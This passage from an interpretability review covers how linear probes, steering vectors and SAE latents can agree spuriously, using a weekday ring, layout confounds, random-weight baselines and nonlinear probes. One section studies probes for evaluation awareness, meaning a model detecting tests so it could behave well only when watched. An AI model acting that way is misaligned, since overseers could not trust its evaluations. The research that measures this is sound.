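Any other pair of neighbouring days works as well as the weekend. For example, labelling Tuesday and Wednesday as positive gives the same cosine of 1, the same scores and the same perfect threshold, along a different direction. The seven pairs of neighbouring days give seven directions, all in one plane, which can hold only two independent variables.

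If we label Wednesday and Saturday instead, the circle still has a line of symmetry that maps each group onto itself, so the cosine between the probe and the mean difference is again 1. But Thursday and Friday, which lie between them, score 0.90, while Wednesday and Saturday score 0.22. No threshold along this direction separates the labelled pair from the other days, so the two methods can agree perfectly without either detecting the category. The weekend probe's success shows that Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle, but the cosine adds no further information.

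### Adding a vector and turning the ring

Steering shows the difference between an arc and a separate variable. If we start from Wednesday, at (−1, 0), and add increasing amounts of the weekend direction, the activation moves along the horizontal line through the centre of the circle. After a distance of 1, it is at the centre, equally far from all seven days. If the later layers score each day by a dot product, every day now gets the same score, zero. After a distance of 2, the activation is back on the circle, midway between Saturday and Sunday.

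Rotating the activation for Wednesday by one seventh of a circle gives the activation for Thursday. A second rotation gives Friday and a third gives Saturday, and each result is an activation that the model actually produces. The same rotation moves any day forward by one, whereas addition would need seven different vectors, one for each starting day.

Real models may behave similarly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering straight across produces less natural outputs than steering along the curve. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday case by steering to points on, inside and outside the ring.

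Steering with a single vector might not expose the mistake. A researcher who moves Wednesday's activation a distance of 2 along the vector and checks only whether the output mentions the weekend will see a success, because the activation lands between Saturday and Sunday. The problem appears at intermediate strengths or from other starting points. Friday begins at (0.22, −0.97), so the same push moves it to (2.22, −0.97), more than twice as far from the centre as any unsteered day.

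We also can't delete the weekend from the ring without disturbing the day, as we could if it were a separate variable. Deleting the first coordinate removes the linear trace of the weekend, but it moves Monday and Tuesday from 0.87 apart to 0.19 apart.

The ring lies in a plane, so it still counts as linear under Yao and colleagues' looser version of the linear representation hypothesis. The example shows that three methods can find the same direction even when the variable is not one-dimensional. It does not show that agreement is as likely for every curved encoding, because the probe and the mean difference can point in different directions if the days are unequally spaced around the ring or the noise is lopsided.

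The single weekend latent is an idealisation too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trained SAE may cover a curved concept with several latents, either a small group that spans the whole curve or many that are each active on one stretch of it. Suppose the SAE learns one latent per day, each with a decoder direction pointing at its own day. Choosing the latent with the largest activity difference then gives Saturday or Sunday, and either has a cosine of 0.90 with the probe. Many researchers would call that a match, although the Saturday latent is inactive on every text about Sunday. A tie between the two latents would hint that something is wrong, but it would not be conclusive, because SAEs also split concepts that do have their own direction.

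## Shared data and shared inputs as sources of agreement

All three methods misrepresent the ring because each returns a vector. The other two rival explanations for their agreement, shared contrast data and structure already in the input, would apply even if every concept were a direction.

### What a confound does to a direction

Suppose that researchers want a direction for "this prompt is a test". The activation contains a vector a if the prompt is a test and a vector b if it has a multiple-choice layout. Let r be the share of tests with that layout minus the share of ordinary prompts with it. The mean difference is then

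v = a + r·b

If every test is multiple-choice and no ordinary prompt is, then r = 1. If the model also does not represent being tested, then a = 0, so v = b and the vector represents only layout. The probe finds the same vector because layout never varies within either group, so the within-group covariance does not reduce its weight. If the SAE has a latent for layout, the usual selection rules would pick it too, just as they could pick one for review length.

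If half the tests and half the ordinary prompts are multiple-choice, r is 0 and the mean difference no longer includes b. Layout varies within both groups, so the probe also gives it less weight. Researchers call this design crossing the confound with the concept.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which could let it behave well only when tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would be unreliable.

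Linear probes for evaluation awareness usually learn to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, so r is close to 1. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four sets of prompts to vary whether a prompt was a test independently of whether it had a benchmark layout. The tests with a benchmark layout came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The tests without one were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. The ordinary prompts without a benchmark layout were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For the ordinary prompts with a benchmark layout, a language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, keeping the user's intent and leaving out any mention of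 evaluation.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so Devbunova resampled the chat messages to match the benchmark lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each set. Devbunova trained a standard probe on these two sets and a paired probe on all four. Both were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

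| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified nearly every user message rewritten in the benchmark layout as a test, with rates of 94.3 to 94.6 per cent at the other layers reported. When the messages were rewritten in an academic tone without that layout, the rate was near zero, so the probe was responding to layout and not to formality. Some early rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing the answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites classified as tests from 55–70 per cent to 94–95 per cent.

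This is strong evidence that the standard probe tracks layout. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the labels record where a prompt came from, not what a reader could infer from it. A person shown a question with four lettered options would also guess that it was a test. A model that represents "I am being tested" and relies mainly on layout to detect tests would produce the same 94.5 per cent. The MuTual result has a similar problem, since the first line of a dialogue may contain no sign of a test, which would make 0 per cent reasonable.

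Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as evidence that it learned the underlying concept. But all the ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the tests do, so the probe may have learned to recognise the source. Its held-out prompts came from the same four sets, and only the original two sets had matched lengths. The probe also classed none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. This would be expected if it had learned the sources, although a model might reasonably take a harmful request for a real one. Devbunova does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent, and notes that the study covers one model and only linear probes.

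### Matched pairs of prompts

Heidari and colleagues avoided the layout confound when they computed their direction. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and computed the mean difference at the last token in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

They then used it to score 100 real user messages from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. In every model, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. It fell below 0.5 at several layers of the Olmo models. In Nemotron, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards.

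The test prompts still differ in layout and source, but the matched pairs do not, so a direction that captured only the difference in the pairs' wording would have no obvious reason to separate benchmark items from chat. The activations must link "evaluator" to benchmark items in some way, whether the model infers that it is being tested or merely associates the word with that style of text. A random direction did not produce the same separation, but benchmark items and chat messages probably differ along many directions, so a tougher control would use pairs that differ in some unrelated way, such as "a doctor" and "a lawyer".

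Steering gives some further support. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of being evaluated. Without steering, at least 93.9 per cent of responses scored 0. Steering activations towards the evaluation side raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction therefore affects the output, but a vector that represents only the idea of an evaluator could have the same effect.

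If the direction measured a belief that the model sometimes states, prompts with more evaluation-like scores should lead to more responses stating it, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the direction's score and the rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models its peak was below that of a random direction. Non-zero ratings are rare, which makes any correlation hard to detect, so this result doesn't show that the direction is wrong. Scoring Devbunova's four sets with the matched-pair direction would be more informative, because it would show whether the direction follows layout when a prompt's layout doesn't match its purpose.

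### Structure that the text supplies

Better contrast data cannot remove separation that comes from the words themselves. This separation can make probes, steering vectors and SAE latents agree closely even in a transformer with random weights, because each token still has its own fixed vector. Suppose "evaluator" and "user" have perpendicular unit vectors x and y, and a researcher records the activation at whichever word appears. If we ignore the changes that later layers make, the steering vector, computed as the mean difference, is x − y. The probe that separates the two points by the widest margin has the same direction, so its cosine with the steering vector is 1. An SAE latent for "evaluator" points along x, and its cosine with the other two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

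Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find interpretable latents in such networks. They used the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token vector, so that a word had no consistent vector.

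Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 100 million tokens of web text and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model described each latent from the texts on which it was most active. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those were the tokens on which the latent was active. Its accuracy curves for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control, across model sizes and layers. Changing the SAE's width and sparsity, or training on a billion tokens, did not alter the general pattern.

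The latents themselves differed, with those from random networks tending to respond to a single token. One in layer 20 of a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic description referred to individuals "possessing or having authority over something". In trained networks, but not random ones, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Some latents in trained networks were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

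Part of the explanation is simple algebra. If an input is a sparse sum of vectors,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂) + …

with the same strengths zᵢ, so the sum is just as sparse. Random weights can therefore pass on sparse structure that was already in the text. In small experiments, a random two-layer network also made word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely than they had been before. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

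They conclude only that high average interpretability scores do not prove that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, and they leave open the possibility that SAEs do. Other measurements do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's own dimensions without an SAE, and its scores fall from 0.801 to 0.608 in Qwen, from 0.763 to 0.603 in Gemma and from 0.844 to 0.679 in Mistral when random weights replace the trained ones. The scores stay above 0.5 because similarities between token vectors survive the random layers.

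Another way to sort latents is by how often they reappear across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. Descriptions of latents that almost never reappeared in other runs mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for latents that almost always reappeared. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes latents in a way that an average interpretability score does not. But reproducible latents may still reflect structure in the input, because some of them respond to single words too.

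Trained weights can also supply structure that is absent from the inputs. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP, a trained image model, while it processed pure noise. Many of the latents responded consistently to recognisable concepts when tested on real photographs.

### SAEs with random parts

A different baseline keeps the trained language model but makes part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three such versions. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values. The second lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder weights at random values.

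The table gives their results, averaged over three seeds, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an SAE that keeps only the most active latents across a batch of inputs. Probing accuracy is for the single latent that best matches each concept, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

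| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The random decoder comes close on probing and the nearly random one on editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At two of the three layers, even the trained SAEs had editing scores of only 0.51 to 0.53, while an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, so the editing comparisons at those layers are not very informative.

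The second baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can turn 37 degrees towards it while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. With a stricter limit of 0.95, its cosine with the concept can reach only 0.31. Under that limit, probing accuracy fell to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681, but most of the performance above chance remained.

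A simpler explanation for the random decoder's probing result is that its encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and probing uses only the latents' activity. The random encoder cannot learn what to respond to, but some of its roughly 74,000 latents will correlate with a concept by chance. These chance correlations are another reason to discount a match between a probe and a latent chosen with labels.

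Benchmark noise makes small gaps hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the tests on one fixed SAE and found that two single-run probing scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the random decoder is 0.029, which is below that threshold. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five can detect differences of 0.004, so it would give a fairer comparison. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

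### Controls for each explanation

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Agreement due to chance or to the algebra | Any confound, because shuffling breaks its link with the labels too |
| Separately built contrast sets | A confound in one set but not the others | A confound in every set |
| Crossed confounds | The confounds that the researcher crossed | Confounds that nobody thought of |
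| Random network | Separation that the input alone supplies | A learned feature that is not the intended concept |

Separately built datasets help most when each method uses a different one. A researcher could compute the mean difference from matched pairs, train the probe on crossed prompts and choose the SAE latent with a third set from different sources. If the results still match, a confound confined to one set cannot explain the agreement. A set that changes the topic but keeps the same benchmark layout would not count as separate.

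For the random-network control, the researcher repeats the whole comparison, including the choice of latent, on a random network with the same texts, and checks whether the trained network gives closer agreement. Matching the size of the trained weights matters because Heap and colleagues found that their rescaled random networks resembled the trained ones more than the untrained originals did. If the random network gives equal agreement, then the agreement isn't evidence that the trained network represents the concept, though it may still represent it.

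Replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear one does not rule out either explanation. If every test in the training data has a benchmark layout and no ordinary prompt does, the labels for "test" and "benchmark layout" are identical, so training any classifier on them produces the same function whichever concept the researcher had in mind. Researchers can tell which concept it learned only by testing it on prompts where the two labels differ. On a random network, a nonlinear probe has the same information about the words as a linear one and can combine it in more ways, so its success is even weaker evidence that the network computed the concept.

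## Tests that do not assume a linear readout

A nonlinear probe can draw curved boundaries, so it can help test whether linear probes, mean differences and SAE latents agree only because each returns a vector. The probe may be a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, or a kernel classifier, which compares each activation with the training examples. Researchers train it on the same activations and labels as a linear probe and compare the two on held-out texts.

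If the nonlinear probe is clearly more accurate, the linear probe has probably missed some information about the labels. If it is no more accurate, a linear readout is enough for those labels, but the activations may still lie on a curve. For example, on the ring of seven days, a linear probe picked out the weekend without error, so no nonlinear probe could have been more accurate.

### When the nonlinear probe does better

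For example, the earlier network marks calm text with 0, joyful text with +1 and angry text with −1, so a probe that squares the number detects "emotional" text perfectly.

Trained networks sometimes do something similar. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units to memorise a sequence and repeat it. These units are an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time into a single running vector. The smallest networks, whose vectors had 48 or 64 numbers, marked each token's position in the sequence by magnitude rather than direction.

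Decimal numbers work in much the same way. The three digits of 372 share one number line, each at its own order of magnitude. No single linear function returns the middle digit of every three-digit number, but you can find the 7 in 372 by first subtracting 300. The number is still the sum 300 + 70 + 2, so parts can combine by addition even where a linear readout fails.

Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because any direction cuts across several of the onion's layers. They are a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis, but a narrow one, because networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 numbers in their hidden state learned to store the tokens in separate linear subspaces. This suggests that networks use magnitude coding partly because their hidden state is too small for separate subspaces.

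A nonlinear probe can also outperform a linear one because the researcher chose the wrong labels. In 2022 Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to recover the board accurately from a model trained on Othello moves, so the encoding looked nonlinear. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues got the accurate linear readout described earlier by labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

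A little algebra shows how both results can be correct. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. The piece belongs to the player about to move when m = c·t is +1. Now suppose that the activation is

h = m·a + t·b

where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length one. Linear probes read m as a·h and t as b·h without error. The colour is

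c = m·t = (a·h)(b·h)

which is a product of two readings. A small neural network can learn to multiply them, but no linear probe can.

The other two methods would also miss colour. If black and white move equally often, the average activation is zero for both black and white pieces, so the mean difference is zero. An SAE latent for "mine" would be active on half of the black pieces and half of the white. All three methods would then correctly find no direction for colour, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not encode the board linearly.

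Holding the other variable fixed can distinguish this situation from a curved encoding. On black's turns t is always +1 and c equals m, so a linear probe for colour trained on those turns should work there and get every piece wrong on white's turns. The "emotional" example has no second variable of this kind. The researcher has to guess which variable to hold fixed, and failing to guess it is not evidence of curvature.

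### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

The nonlinear probe may also outperform the linear one because it is better at memorising. If the activations identify each word, a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of the words, whether or not the model represents those labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using newspaper text that linguists had marked with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have encoded tags drawn at random after its training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising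 its tag.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 20 points higher on the random one. Its advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that the linear probe missed anything. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since it got 71 per cent of the random tags right.

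On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the MLP scored 92.3 per cent and the simpler bilinear probe 89.0 per cent. The MLP did slightly better still on the matching control task, at 93.0 per cent. It can therefore memorise, and its 3.3-point lead on the real task may have come from doing so, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell.

Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Very small hidden layers worked better, as did a penalty on large weights at some settings.

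Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view and argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this account, it doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task" or "found the structure", because it could not have predicted the label without that information. Pimentel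 and colleagues also object that preferring selective probes penalises memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language, because the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table.

If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Researchers would then learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. A network with random weights would pass the test just as well if it also produced different activations for every sentence.

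Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared BERT, a 2018 language model that takes context into account, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores it. For parts of speech, their MLP probes extracted more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In English, the probes reduced uncertainty about the part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. For grammatical dependencies, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. FastText could not beat BERT if the probes were perfect, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the cases where it did to limited training data.

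They conclude that research should concentrate on how easily a probe can extract information. For the linear hypothesis, this largely removes the conflict with Hewitt and Liang, because the hypothesis is about the form in which a network holds information, not the amount. A linear probe is useful for testing the hypothesis because it cannot extract information that requires a nonlinear readout. A nonlinear probe provides a reference point, but it needs a control task so that its extra capacity is not mistaken for extra information. Causal tests with nonlinear alignment maps have a similar problem.

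Other researchers have proposed different controls. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who has the activations. The message is longer if the probe has to memorise, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

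Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gives the probing question to a pretrained language model as a prompt. The method was 74 per cent accurate on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

A more recent example uses a control designed for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat it in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a LLaMA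 model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. This control requires labels that vary among activations at the same position. Similarly, shuffling labels within each source would not work on an evaluation-awareness dataset in which all the tests come from one source and all the ordinary prompts from another.

### Linear readout from random features

Nonlinear probes often do no better than linear ones. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared linear concept vectors with two nonlinear classifiers on the final activations of three vision models. Some of the linear methods separated the concepts as well as the nonlinear classifiers did.

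Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, question how much a linear probe's success reveals about the network. Suppose a network turns an input x into d numbers, each of the form cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) with random wⱼ and bⱼ. A linear probe takes a sum of these d waves with learned weights. With enough waves at different frequencies and offsets, it can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input. If the position of an object is such a function, a linear probe can read it from the random features even though the network has learned nothing about objects.

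So a linear probe can succeed on two very different kinds of network. Kutluozen and colleagues call one a linear world model. Its activation is

h = W·z + μ + ε

where z lists the factors that generated the input, such as the positions of the objects, W and μ are fixed, and the remainder ε is small. In the other kind, which they call a kernel machine, a linear probe can read the factors but most of the variation in h has nothing to do with a linear function of them. The distinction concerns the claim about variance from the list of six, and it is stricter than the claim that each factor has a direction.

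They measure ordinary probing by forward R², the share of the variance in the factors that a linear function of the activation predicts. Forward R² is close to 1 for both kinds of network, so they add three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in the activation that a linear function of the factors predicts. Spectral concentration measures to what extent the leading directions of variance are linear functions of the factors. In the transfer test, they train a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and apply it under another.

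To check the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated inputs from two factors. They passed the factors through 256 fixed random waves and then through a two-layer network, which they either left with random weights or trained to report the factors. They trained it with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 1,024 hidden units the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
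|---|---|---|
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The random network had already reached a forward R² of about 1 with 100 hidden units. The two trained networks differed because of weight decay, as Kutluozen and colleagues had predicted. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalizing large weights pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance. In the network trained with weight decay, two directions carried 99.6 per cent of the variance, against 25 per cent in the random network. The transfer test was less decisive, since very wide random networks matched the trained ones.

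These measures are all linear, and Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low. For example, suppose the factor is an angle θ, spread evenly from 0 to 2π, and the activation is (cos θ, sin θ). The factor determines the activation completely, yet the best linear function of θ predicts only 3/π², or about 30 per cent, of the activation's variance. A low reverse R² can therefore mean either that the encoding is curved or that the factor accounts for little of the activation.

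The reverse R² can also be low for a concept that a single direction encodes perfectly. Suppose an activation has ten perpendicular directions with a variance of 1 each, and the concept is one of them. The forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 0.1. Kutluozen and colleagues correct for this by dividing by a ceiling, the largest share of variance that the same number of directions could carry. Here the ceiling is also 0.1, so the corrected score is 1. But if the other nine directions have a variance of 4, the reverse R² falls to 1/37 and the ceiling is 4/37, so the corrected score is only 0.25, even though the concept is encoded exactly as before.

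### Results for trained vision models

The argument about random features holds in the limit of very many features. Kutluozen and colleagues tested whether it matters in a network of ordinary size. They used DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, whose activations have 768 numbers. They generated 10,000 drawings in each of two styles. Both styles used the same layout of four people and two animals, which gives twelve position coordinates. They compared the pretrained model with the same architecture given random weights.

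| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling, one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probe correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

(The last two rows use activations averaged over patches of the image, and the others use the model's summary token.)

Random features do not explain the probe's success on DINOv3. A better-tuned probe raised the random network's forward R² to 0.66, still well below DINOv3's 0.88, and the random network did especially badly on the small animals. Part of the linear readout therefore comes from training. Part of the directions' accuracy also remains when the drawing style changes. However, the positions account for only about a third of the variance that twelve directions could carry, which is far from a linear world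 model.

Six vision transformers trained in three different ways all had a higher reverse R² than their random counterparts on these drawings. On photographs of faces, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11 per cent with random weights. But on two standard sets of generated images, the pretrained model had a higher forward R² and a lower reverse R² than its random counterpart. A high reverse R² alone therefore does not prove learning, because the random networks' activations varied in only a few directions on these images, and a few factors could account for much of their variance.

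As DINOv3 models got larger, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A bigger model probably represents more things besides the positions of these people and animals, so the positions would make up a smaller share of its representation without being any less linear. This is a good reason not to hold concept directions to the standard of a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions that fail their diagnostics to steer poorly on unfamiliar inputs, but they have not tested this or tried the diagnostics on a language model.

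### Rings, spokes and belief manifolds

The diagnostics do not determine the shape of an encoding. To study the shape, researchers look at the activations for many values of a concept, then intervene on them to test whether the shape affects the model's behavior.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) began *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by defining when a concept needs two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, but the points of a ring are not, because one coordinate restricts the other under any rotation of the axes.

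Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for multi-dimensional features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

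The SAEs in this study contained the rings, but no single latent displayed one. A researcher who inspected the latents one by one would have found several that respond to days and could have stopped without finding the ring.

More recently, Gupta and colleagues tested in *Spokes, not a Ring* whether the points between two days on the ring represent anything in the model. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they drew a smooth curve through the seven average activations and steered along it. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When they steered at layer 28, near the output, it changed more smoothly, as earlier work on manifold steering had reported. Smooth changes under late steering are therefore weak evidence for a continuous variable.

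They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the ring. Changing the time in prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}." moved the activation mostly along a direction nearly perpendicular (88 degrees) to the plane of the ring. Within the plane, it shifted the activation by at most 6 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along the off-ring part of the difference between late and early changed it by one to two hours.

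Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps in the ring either. They moved the activation inwards from one of the two days rather than round the ring towards the other. In excerpts from web pages, the text before the day mostly shifted the activations for all seven days by the same vector. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

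These findings make the best-known curved encoding look somewhat more linear. Time of day has its own direction, context mostly adds a vector, and each day looks like a direction whose strength falls when the text is less certain. However, the findings contradict the claim that the day of the week takes up one dimension. Gupta and colleagues caution that the names of the days are separate tokens, which accounts for some of the step-like response, though part of it remained when they excluded those tokens from the output. They also cite Feucht and colleagues, who found a model that represents a cyclic concept on a circle but does not use the circle for its arithmetic.

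The day of the week has only seven values, so it may be a poor test of continuity. Belief manifolds are a better test. In 2026, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from bell-shaped distributions. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the mean and spread of the list. When the mean varied and the spread stayed fixed, the activations traced a curve.

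Sarfati and colleagues then steered the model from one mean to another. Adding a vector along the straight line changed the mean of the model's predictions but also widened their spread. Following the curve changed the mean and left the spread nearly constant over a range of values. Linear probes trained to recognise one value worked for nearby values but not for distant ones. A probe and a mean difference for "large mean against small mean" could both succeed on such a model, and a researcher would notice the unwanted change in spread only by measuring it. The curves for mean and spread also did not combine by simple addition, and the errors were largest far from the point where Sarfati and colleagues had anchored the curves.

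Other quantities give an open curve instead of a ring. In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described one for the number of characters in the current line of text, which a model needs to decide where to break the line. Bhalla and colleagues report curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. In their examples the output changed smoothly as they steered from one value to the next. They steered at layer 19, so given the weekday result, the test would be worth repeating at an early layer.

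### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

An SAE can cover a curve with one small group of latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or with different latents for different stretches, which they call tiling. In capture, the group's activations change smoothly along the curve.

To see whether SAEs capture or tile these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues trained them on artificial activations, each a sum of positions on a few known curves and surfaces. Capture was best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer, the SAE split each shape across unrelated groups of latents, and with more, it used many redundant latents for each point, which they call dilution. They report that SAEs trained on real models mix capture and tiling, with the same dilution.

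This could explain why SAEs trained from different random starting values often have different latents, since a curve can be cut into stretches in many equally good ways. It also means that a match with a probe can mislead, as it did with the latent for Saturday. If a model encodes temperature along a curve, a researcher who picks a latent by comparing texts about freezing and hot weather may get one that covers only the hottest stretch.

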